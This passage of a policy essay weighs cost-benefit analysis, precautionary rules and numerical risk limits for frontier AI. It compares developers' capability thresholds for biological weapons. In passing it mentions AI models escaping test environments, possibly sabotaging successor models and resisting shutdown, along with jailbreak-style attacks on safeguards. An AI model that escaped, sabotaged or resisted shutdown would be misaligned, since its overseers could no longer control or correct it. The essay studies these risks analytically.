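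The paper's baseline result fails a simple check. Under its assumptions, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending would cost $85,000 per person. Yet the paper recommends spending more than one and a half years' GDP in total. The March 2025 version appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

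The general argument survives this correction. With a 5% risk instead of 1%, the best amount to spend on safety is about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But the correction makes the conclusion depend more than the paper suggests on the size of the risk and on a guess about how much safety spending can reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

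### Counting people not yet born

Including future generations does not change the break-even risk if AI is the only way to become rich. In the tenfold example with a γ of 2, every generation would gain 0.9 units from success and lose 6 from extinction. Counting more generations multiplies the total gain and the total loss by the same factor, so the break-even risk stays at 13%. Population size and the discount rate cancel out of Jones's first model for the same reason.

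The result changes if humanity would become just as rich without AI, only later. Suppose ordinary growth would make the next generation, and all those after it, ten times richer. Only people alive now then receive the 0.9-unit gain from AI, but they would lose 6 units from extinction and each later generation would lose 6.9. Counting one later generation of the same size lowers the break-even risk from 13% to 6.5%. Counting nine lowers it to 1.3%, and counting 99 lowers it to 0.13%.

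Much therefore depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analysis reduces the weight of future benefits and losses. At 3% a year, a loss a century from now counts for about one-nineteenth as much as the same loss today, while at 1% it counts for more than a third as much. When Jones lowers the discount rate in his second model, the acceptable risk for a singularity, with a γ of 2, falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does.

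If AI also halves the death rate, he gets the opposite result, and the acceptable risk rises to 91%. With so little discounting, a world with the lower death rate is worth about eleven times as much as one without it, partly because the population keeps growing faster. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk.

Both figures again assume that only AI can lengthen lives. If medicine would reach the same point in a century or two, people in the distant future would have long lives with or without AI, unless humanity went extinct. Giving those people more weight would then lower the acceptable risk, as it does in the case of wealth.

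Governments may not need to settle how much weight future people deserve before spending more to prevent catastrophes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to letting the enormous number of possible future people dominate policy, because this would require reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government cannot adopt as policy. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

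### When the probabilities are guesses

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that giving probabilities for events such as nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots misleads everyone, and that people can only tell stories about such events. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), defends using probabilities. Following Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had assigned them, whether or not they admit it. A regulator who does nothing about a possible danger has in effect bet that acting is not worthwhile.

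This is right, but the bet shows only which side of the break-even point the regulator is on. It provides no evidence. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on that estimate.

Imprecision in a risk estimate matters more when the estimate is close to the break-even risk. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, and nobody can tell those two risks apart. If the break-even risk were 0.1% and most informed estimates were between 1% and 10%, a rough guess would be good enough.

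### Fat tails

Even people who agree on how to assign probabilities may not get a finite expected loss. Phillips-Robins describes the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, which concerns risks with fat-tailed distributions, where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve. Under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences, the theorem implies that the expected loss from such a risk is infinite and that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger.

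This can happen on the scale where life is worth 7 − 1/c. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on without end. The losses are 1, 3, 7 and 15 units, and they keep roughly doubling while the probabilities halve. Each step therefore adds between 0.01 and 0.02 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, although the chance of any loss is only 2%. If each step were a quarter as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely, the total would be less than 0.03.

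Nobody can tell from ordinary experience whether a distribution is a bell curve or has a fat tail, because the two differ mostly in how likely they make events that have never happened. Weitzman wrote about climate change. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide has about a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. If the distribution is a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%.

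The expected loss is finite, because nothing worse can happen to humanity than extinction, but its size depends on where the analyst caps the loss. In the example, a cap of 6 units, the value of everyone's life today, reduces the expected loss to 0.055. Counting nine future generations as well raises the cap to 60 and more than doubles the expected loss, to 0.118. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should treat such numbers as indicating a direction and should not take them literally.

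### Tiny chances of vast losses

A related worry is that very small probabilities of catastrophe could decide whether a project goes ahead. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then have an expected cost of at least $600 million, which the project's benefits would have to exceed. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that would crush the planet into a tiny, dense sphere. The probability was extremely small, but it could have justified a ban if survival were valued highly enough. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might end the world, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's Mugging.

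Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more, and then make the same kind of trade again. After enough of these trades, each of which seemed reasonable, they are betting on an almost impossible event.

Phillips-Robins suggests using prior experience to judge claims about very large benefits. Most policies have modest effects, so a claim that a policy will save ten lives is believable, but a claim that it will save ten billion is probably wrong. If credibility falls faster than the claimed benefit grows, larger claims have lower expected value. He would also require officials to make a plausible case in words whenever their calculations depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

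This objection is weaker against worry about AI in general, because a 5% risk is not tiny. It applies better to single decisions, because a company that releases one more model might raise the total risk by one in a million or not at all, and no test could show which.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Total expected benefits can exceed total expected harms even if one group gets all the benefits and another suffers all the harm. Jones shows that people would disagree about the gamble even if everyone shared the gains, because poor people benefit more from extra consumption. With a γ of 2 and a 2% annual risk, his first model implies that anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the US average should want to run the AI, at least for a while, and anyone who consumes more should refuse. Most of the world's population consumes less than that, but the gamble makes sense for them only if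 the new wealth reaches them.

The traditional defence of cost-benefit analysis is that when gains exceed losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This works tolerably well when a factory ruins a fishery, but nobody can compensate people who have died, and extinction would also leave no winners to provide compensation.

Distributional analysis sets out the effects on each group separately. LawAI has recommended making it standard for US regulations and including future generations among the groups. Officials could then see which groups would benefit and which would bear the harms, but they would still have to decide whether the trade is fair. Jones observes that AI companies impose huge costs and risks on others, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A company that bears only part of the loss will have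 a higher break-even probability of catastrophe than society does.

### What US federal guidance says

Circular A-4 is the US government's manual for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issued it in 2003. It covers rules written by federal agencies, so it does not apply to a company's own decision to release a model.

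While the 2003 text was in force, Phillips-Robins wrote a paper that proposed adding an explicit discussion of catastrophic and existential risks to it. In his view, agencies mostly ignored these risks. No public regulatory analysis had tried to put a value on reducing the risk of pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI, and the Supreme Court had allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. He thought quantifying these risks would make them harder to overlook and force officials to give reasons that others could examine. He preferred this approach to the precautionary principle, partly because cost-benefit analysis was too entrenched in Washington to replace. He also proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field.

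The office published a draft revision in April 2023. In a footnote, it encouraged analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. For irreversible outcomes, it said agencies might benefit from a "real options" analysis, which estimates option value. It also proposed a lower discount rate and raised the idea of a rate that declines over time.

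LawAI welcomed all this but also asked for a minimum period that every analysis must cover, wording that would make even very unlikely catastrophes count as "important" effects, and instructions on how to value options. It also suggested a discount rate of zero in some cases of irreversible harm. LawAI argued that discounting assumes people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, which makes no sense for something that is permanently lost.

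Praise for the British approach, which includes a yearly chance of catastrophe in the discount rate, is less justified. Including that chance raises the rate, so benefits to future generations count for less. The method also takes the risk as given, so it doesn't help judge a policy meant to reduce that risk.

The final revision of Circular A-4 came out in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, calls the Circular a durable framework that has served through six administrations. It has lasted partly because the attempt to update it failed. An agency that wanted to regulate frontier models today would again work from the 2003 guidance, which lacks the footnote on catastrophic risk.

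## Precautionary rules

Cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities, and nobody has good ones for the worst outcomes of AI. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Its supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, which came too late to prevent much of the damage.

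### Damage, evidence and remedy

The precautionary principle has dozens of wordings, but most have the same three parts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. The economist Alan Randall describes the structure roughly like this: if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity threatens harm worse than T, we should apply a remedy stronger than R. The versions differ in how they define E, T and R.

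| Version | Threat | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without postponement |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
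| Strictest versions | Significant harm | Uncertainty about how bad or how likely it is | No activity until science shows that the harm will not occur |

The Rio wording, from a United Nations conference, is the standard weak version. Under it, governments can't use unsettled science as an excuse for inaction, but they still decide which measures are worth their cost. Anthropic follows something like it in keeping its protections against biological weapons even though it hasn't measured the danger. The strictest versions would stop frontier AI altogether, because no experiment can show that a model will never contribute to a disaster.

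Opponents of regulation have often succeeded by arguing that a link to harm was unproven, even when there was some evidence for it. This history casts doubt on Sunstein's view that the weak version is trivial because everyone already agrees that regulators needn't wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak version limits which decision methods people may use. If a method can't produce an answer without numerical probabilities that nobody has, relying on it amounts to using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

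### The least bad worst case

Many people interpret precaution as maximin, a rule from decision theory that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. In the earlier release example, releasing a model brings 100 units if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, while never releasing it brings zero in both cases. Maximin therefore rejects release, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. Using a test that catches 99% of unsafe models wouldn't change the choice, because the worst case of releasing a model that passed is still a loss of 1,000.

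Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible 8 units to avoid losing 1.

Minimax regret is a less cautious rule that also works without probabilities. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result any choice would have produced in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Releasing the model has a maximum regret of 1,000 and withholding it has a maximum regret of 100, so this rule also favours withholding. But in Bostrom's simplest calculation, launching superintelligence either gains 1,360 years of life or loses 40, and minimax regret favours launching while maximin forbids it. So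 not knowing the probabilities doesn't settle how cautious to be. With two options and two possible outcomes, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating both outcomes as equally likely, which is a strong assumption about the probabilities the rule is meant to avoid using.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to keep maximin but restrict it to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the work of John Rawls:

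- nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Knowledge of the likelihoods is certainly insecure for a frontier model. There is no observed rate for events that have never happened, and the 5% or 10% in the survey Jones cites concerns AI in general, not a single release. Almost anyone would still consider a slightly improved model, released to the same users behind the same filters, less dangerous than the first model able to run a biology laboratory by itself, but a decision-maker applying maximin would have to ignore that knowledge.

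Whether the forgone gains are minor depends on the precaution. Three more months of testing usually means giving up little. A permanent halt to all stronger models could mean giving up cures for major diseases, which people with those diseases would not consider minor. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Few people treat their own deaths that way, since they accept small risks of dying for the convenience of driving, but they may feel differently about the death of everyone.

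Everyone would consider mass death unacceptable. But for a precautionary rule to apply, the cautious option must also guarantee an outcome that is at least acceptable, and withholding one model guarantees little if a rival releases an equivalent one.

Most of the disagreement is about the requirement that the worst case be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary rule, asks for scientific reasons to take a threat seriously, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a coherent explanation of how it would happen. A threat can pass this test and still be very improbable. Attacks with biological weapons pass easily, because people have made such weapons. Large cyberattacks pass too, now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. It is less clear whether human extinction through loss of control passes. Models have escaped from test environments, but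 the path from there to extinction has many more steps, none of which has a precedent.

Tests of a model's abilities can help determine whether the rule applies, even though maximin itself doesn't use them. If a model repeatedly fails at the basic steps of making a pathogen, a pandemic made possible by that model is no longer a realistic outcome, and the rule doesn't apply. Gardiner's conditions support a limited delay when tests find a specific dangerous ability. They support a permanent halt much less strongly, mainly because the forgone gains would be so large.

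Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harms calls for special precautions against worst cases even when regulators can't reliably estimate how likely they are. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe is. Politicians delay when the burdens of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. And sometimes regulators face real uncertainty, with no usable probability.

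A careful cost-benefit analysis would already correct for neglect and delay. Only the point about uncertainty goes beyond it, and even there Sunstein wants regulators to consider what they would lose by eliminating the worst case. His principle is therefore milder than maximin. It is also easier to apply to a frontier model, because it allows the forgone gains to be large as long as regulators count them.

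### Precautions have risks too

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost is high. He objects that every option, including regulation, carries such a risk, so the principle forbids everything.

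If a developer releases a model that is good at designing both pathogens and vaccines, someone may use it to start a pandemic. If the developer withholds it, the next natural pandemic may kill millions whom a faster vaccine would have saved. If only the developer's staff use it, it may sabotage its successors. If the government bans such models, the work may move to secret military programmes with worse safeguards. Each of these paths could end in mass death, so limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes doesn't help. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a precautionary rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some minimum, so it would leave no options here.

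In practice, people who invoke a strong precautionary principle reach a decision only by concentrating on some dangers and overlooking others. Someone who thinks about engineered pandemics will demand a ban, while someone who thinks about natural ones will demand a release, and both can claim to be following the same principle. The choice of danger determines the result, but nobody has to defend that choice.

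Randall replies that this objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle mention only serious harm, and in the historical cases the risks were often very unequal. This is a good answer for asbestos, but it doesn't show that the risks are unequal for AI, where both sides can describe scenarios with millions of deaths.

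Steel's answer is more useful because it gives a procedure. He requires the three parts of a precautionary rule to be proportional to one another. This means the rule must be consistent, so it can't recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. It must also be efficient, so regulators choose the cheapest precaution it can consistently recommend. To build such a rule, regulators first set a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm. They then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't contradict itself.

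A precautionary rule might aim to prevent a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. If the only evidence it requires is that someone can imagine how the harm would happen, the rule forbids both releasing the model and withholding it, so it is inconsistent. Regulators could instead require a known mechanism and tests in which the model gave real help with the hardest steps. The rule might still forbid an unrestricted release, but it would probably allow withholding the model from the public, particularly if vaccine researchers had supervised access to it. Efficiency would then be a reason to prefer vetted access to deleting the model.

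This resolves the objection that precaution is incoherent, but to find the right standard, regulators have to compare how well the evidence supports each danger. That is close to the rough judgement of probability that precaution was supposed to avoid. Precaution is also harder to apply consistently when the remedy is larger. Supervised access makes up for much of what is lost by withholding one model, but nothing similar makes up for what is lost under a worldwide ban.

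### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by restricting a harmless model or by allowing a harmful one. Scientists mostly guard against the equivalent of the first error, which is claiming an effect that doesn't exist. In many fields, they accept an effect only if results at least as strong as theirs would turn up less than 5% of the time without it. This standard makes sense when a missed discovery can still be made later, but less sense when the missed effect is a danger to the public. Some philosophers therefore interpret the precautionary principle as a preference for false alarms over missed dangers in regulation, though not in science.

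How strong this preference should be depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of restricting a harmless model, M the cost of allowing a harmful one, and p the probability before testing that the model is harmful. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the number of times more likely that result is from a harmful model than from a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

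likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × F/M

In the release example, F is 100, M is 1,000 and p is 5%, so the right side is 19 × 0.1, or 1.9. With no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator should allow the release. Anyone who wants to stop it needs a test result at least 1.9 times as likely from a harmful model as from a harmless one. If M rises above 1,900 while F and p stay the same, the right side falls below 1 and the burden of proof shifts to those who want the release.

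| Cost of allowing a harmful model (M) | Who needs evidence | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Whoever wants to restrict the model | 1.9 times as likely if the model is harmful |
| 1,900 | Neither side | Any evidence decides the matter |
| 10,000 | The developer | About 5 times as likely if the model is harmless |
| 100,000 | The developer | About 53 times as likely if the model is harmless |

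The model has a 5% chance of being harmful in every row. Only the stakes change, and that is enough to turn a presumption of safety into a presumption of danger. In the last row, if 95% of harmless models pass a test, a pass is strong enough evidence to overturn the presumption of danger only if fewer than 2% of harmful models also pass. In Bostrom's example of an uninformative test, the safer system is barely more likely to pass than the riskier one.

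The cost of a precaution matters as much as the size of the harm. Suppose that limiting access to vetted users would prevent the same harm as a ban, but at a cost of 10 instead of 100. Then even with M at 1,000, the burden falls on the developer, who needs evidence about five times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. Who should bear the burden of proof therefore depends on what happens if they fail to meet it.

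Signal detection theory also accounts for how well a test separates harmful models from harmless ones. Suppose harmless models score 0 on average in a test of dangerous abilities and harmful ones score 2, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If M is 100,000, the best policy is to restrict every model that scores above about −1. This restricts 84% of harmless models and misses about one harmful model in 700. If a better test separates the averages by 4 points, the best cutoff restricts only 16% of harmless models without missing more of the harmful ones.

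If the averages are only half a point apart, the best cutoff is so low that almost every model fails. The regulator should then restrict the model without waiting for the result, since no likely score would change the decision. In this case, the precautionary principle follows from weighing how likely and how harmful each mistake is. If restricting a harmless model were the much worse mistake, the same poor test would justify immediate approval, which is roughly what some industry groups want from a rival "innovation principle". With better tests, regulators could rely more on the results and less on either principle.

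The calculation fails for anyone who considers one of the errors infinitely bad. If M is infinite, F/M is zero and no evidence could justify a release. People who consider extinction, or interference with innovation, infinitely bad can't settle their disagreement by improving the tests.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer means that the developer must show safety to some stated standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy corrects the common misreading that this requires absolute certainty. Having to show safety also gives a company a reason to study a product that it might prefer not to examine if the product counted as safe until someone proved otherwise. This incentive is especially important for frontier models because hardly anyone outside the developer can examine them before release.

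### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The most prominent strong precautionary proposal for AI is a one-sentence statement from October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks. It calls for superintelligence development to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

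In Randall's terms, the threat is extreme, the evidence required is modest and the remedy is about as strong as possible. The preamble mentions concerns about human extinction, economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control, but doesn't claim that any of these is likely. The prohibition covers development as well as release, and remains in place until most scientists accept the case for safety.

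Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the proposal, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. That is hard to accept literally because the proposal uses the word "prohibition", but he is right that it mainly shifts the burden of proof to developers. Medicines are already regulated this way, and few people would call that a ban on drugs. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes US drug approval as a precautionary system in which the developer must show that a treatment meets safety standards before selling it.

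However, a drug company may make and test its drug to gather the evidence. Under the statement, nobody could build the system that scientists are supposed to agree about, so the evidence would have to come from theory and weaker models. Randall thinks a good remedy should both protect people and produce more knowledge about the threat. A prohibition protects people if it holds, but it produces knowledge only if someone also funds safety research. If Bostrom is right that researchers would learn most from the finished system, the consensus might never come. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that studying the finished system could itself cause a catastrophe.

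The statement better satisfies Gardiner's condition about forgone gains. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and it distinguishes them from superintelligence, which it defines as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If tools can deliver most of the benefits, a prohibition would sacrifice much less than its critics fear. But the benefits Bostrom counts, such as an end to ageing, may require something closer to superintelligence.

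The separation also makes the prohibition hard to apply. A developer can say in good faith that its next model is a tool, and so is the one after that, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a prohibited system. More recent demands concern things that are easier to observe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which several trade unions and religious groups endorsed, repeats both conditions for superintelligence. It would also forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist being switched off, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, Aguirre, speaking for the institute, welcomed their support for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

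Four days later, the institute's policy director called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Inspectors could look for this activity today, but they would have to decide where it begins at a company like Anthropic, whose model already writes most of the code.

Public buy-in has no counterpart in cost-benefit analysis. Even if every scientist agreed that the odds were excellent, the superintelligence statement would still forbid the project without public support. This is close to Häggström's demand for consent, and to the Wingspread statement, which required an open and democratic process that included the people affected. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the superintelligence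 statement and 5% support for the status quo. A poll by the organisers is weak evidence of exact numbers, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The poll suggests that developers don't have public buy-in at present, but it doesn't show what would count as having it.

### Models with no fixed purpose

The American Enterprise Institute argues that precautionary regulation is a poor fit for large language models in particular. It says the European Union's AI Act applies a precautionary approach designed for earlier AI, which found patterns in large datasets. The Act classifies applications by expected risk and requires strict testing of the high-risk ones, but a general-purpose language model has no single application to classify. The institute therefore prefers rules for particular uses to overarching rules for AI. It also warns that precaution can distort priorities,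 protect established firms from competition and hold back innovation.

Regulators can test a drug against the disease it is meant to treat, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a language model. Developers therefore could not meet a requirement to show that a model is safe in every possible use. Unforeseen uses also undermine the calculation of F and M, because both depend on them.

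For catastrophic misuse, the best place to intervene is often the model itself, before it reaches people whose purposes nobody can check. Rules for particular uses suit a hospital that wants software to read X-rays, because the hospital has a known purpose and a regulator can check the results. But someone who wants help making a pathogen won't register that use, and if the model has open weights, there may be no company able to notice it.

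The institute's argument is therefore strong against a broad rule that treats every general-purpose model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, but weak against a narrow rule that applies when tests find a particular ability, such as expert help with the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. Regulators can apply the narrow rule without foreseeing every use of a model if they have a short list of abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and tests good enough to find them. The AI Act also goes beyond applications by placing separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

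## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

People who agree that a danger is serious can still disagree about how small its probability must be to be acceptable. Many older industries settle this in advance by setting a maximum probability for a given harm. A company that wants to build a chemical plant or sell an aircraft then knows what limit it has to meet, and it can't easily redefine "safe enough" after spending the money.

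### How older industries set limits

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the American rule for aircraft. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit is one such failure every 20 years.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an upper and a lower limit on risk, with a wide band between them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for everyone. Above the upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to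 HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards.

Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The main precedent is a Court of Appeal case about an unsafe road in a mine, in which the judges weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The test favours safety, because an operator can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

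Suppose a chemical site has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. That is 0.005 expected deaths a year, and preventing them is worth $50,000 a year at $10 million per life. A safety system that removed the whole risk for $80,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, since $80,000 isn't grossly more than $50,000. Nobody can say exactly where gross disproportion begins, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance.

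In practice, the upper limits rarely matter. The risk of death for British construction workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the protection comes from established good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. AI regulators would find this hard to copy at present, because HSE takes good practice from legislation, official codes and recognised standards bodies, while good practice for frontier models is still largely what developers have chosen to do.

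European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, rather than setting a numerical limit. This rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, works for railways because existing railways have accident records. Frontier models have no such record for catastrophes. A developer that compares its model with a rival's can also pass the test while the risk from both keeps rising.

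### From 50 deaths to a million

HSE proposes a separate limit for large accidents, under which an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls its limits guidelines and says this one applies directly only to major industrial installations. Using it for AI is therefore an analogy, but a helpful one, because it sets a maximum probability for an accident with roughly the number of victims that California's SB 53 uses.

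HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, which comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If larger accidents must also stay within 0.01 expected deaths a year, their tolerable probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Someone who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 20 accidents with 50 deaths each would want the probability to fall faster, for example in inverse proportion to the square of the number of deaths.

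| Deaths in one event | Limit a year, in proportion to deaths | Limit a year, with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 10^20 |

No current test could show that an AI model meets the limit for a million deaths, a yearly rate below 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Nuclear engineers instead calculate how often each component fails and combine the results, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which a chatbot could lead to a pandemic.

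The last row also shows why HSE's limits for individuals would be far too loose for extinction. If everyone dies together, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year. Yet some estimates of AI risk exceed even that limit. A 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year. A limit can therefore be useful even if no developer can prove compliance, because a developer that believes such an estimate knows it is over the limit.

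Applying a limit to each model separately would also let the total risk grow with the number of models. HSE's limit for large accidents covers a single activity, such as all the chemical plants one company runs at one location. Someone living beside one site is usually safe from an explosion at another, but a pandemic made possible by any frontier model could reach the same eight billion people. Ten developers that each kept their yearly risk to 1 in 100 million could together impose a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and someone would have to divide it among the companies.

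### Thresholds for what a model can do

Developers have mostly avoided numerical risk limits and use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. They do this mainly because they can test abilities before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if, among other conditions, the company can measure the relevant ability. A test can show whether a model helps a biology student with a difficult laboratory step, but not how many people will try to start a pandemic next year.

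The risk from a model depends on its safeguards and on how many people try to misuse it, as well as on its capability. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 groups a year want to use a model to cause a pandemic, that 1% of them get past its safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those succeed with everything else they need to do. The yearly probability that one of them causes a pandemic is then 20 × 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 5,000. If the developer publishes the weights and the safeguards no longer work, the probability rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 50, even though the model's capability is the same.

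Working backwards from a limit can also show what kinds of protection a developer would need. To keep the chance of a pandemic with a million deaths below 1 in 100 million a year, the safeguards in this example could fail in at most 1 in 2 million attempts. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. That total isn't a failure rate for requests about weapons, but it suggests that developers are far from being able to achieve 1 in 2 million. So the developer would also need to limit who can use the model, or keep the dangerous knowledge out of it.

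The table compares the four companies' thresholds for biological weapons. All four also cover chemical weapons, and Google adds nuclear and radiological ones.

| Developer | Thresholds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | High: secure the weights, and add misuse safeguards before external release. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
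| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: helps them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Release only once Google judges the residual risk acceptable. At the critical level, this also takes a safety case |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Moderate or lower, high, or critical, depending on how much the model contributes to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Develop or deploy a model that contributes substantially only with validated safeguards |
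| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. Could replace world-leading specialists in developing new ones | Keep or strengthen existing protections against misuse, and recommend heightened safeguards for the whole industry |

The similarities between these thresholds suggest that the companies share a view of the danger. All four consider how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each focus at some level on attackers who lack top expertise or large resources. The companies are less consistent about the scale of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while for new weapons Anthropic considers events at least as bad as COVID-19.

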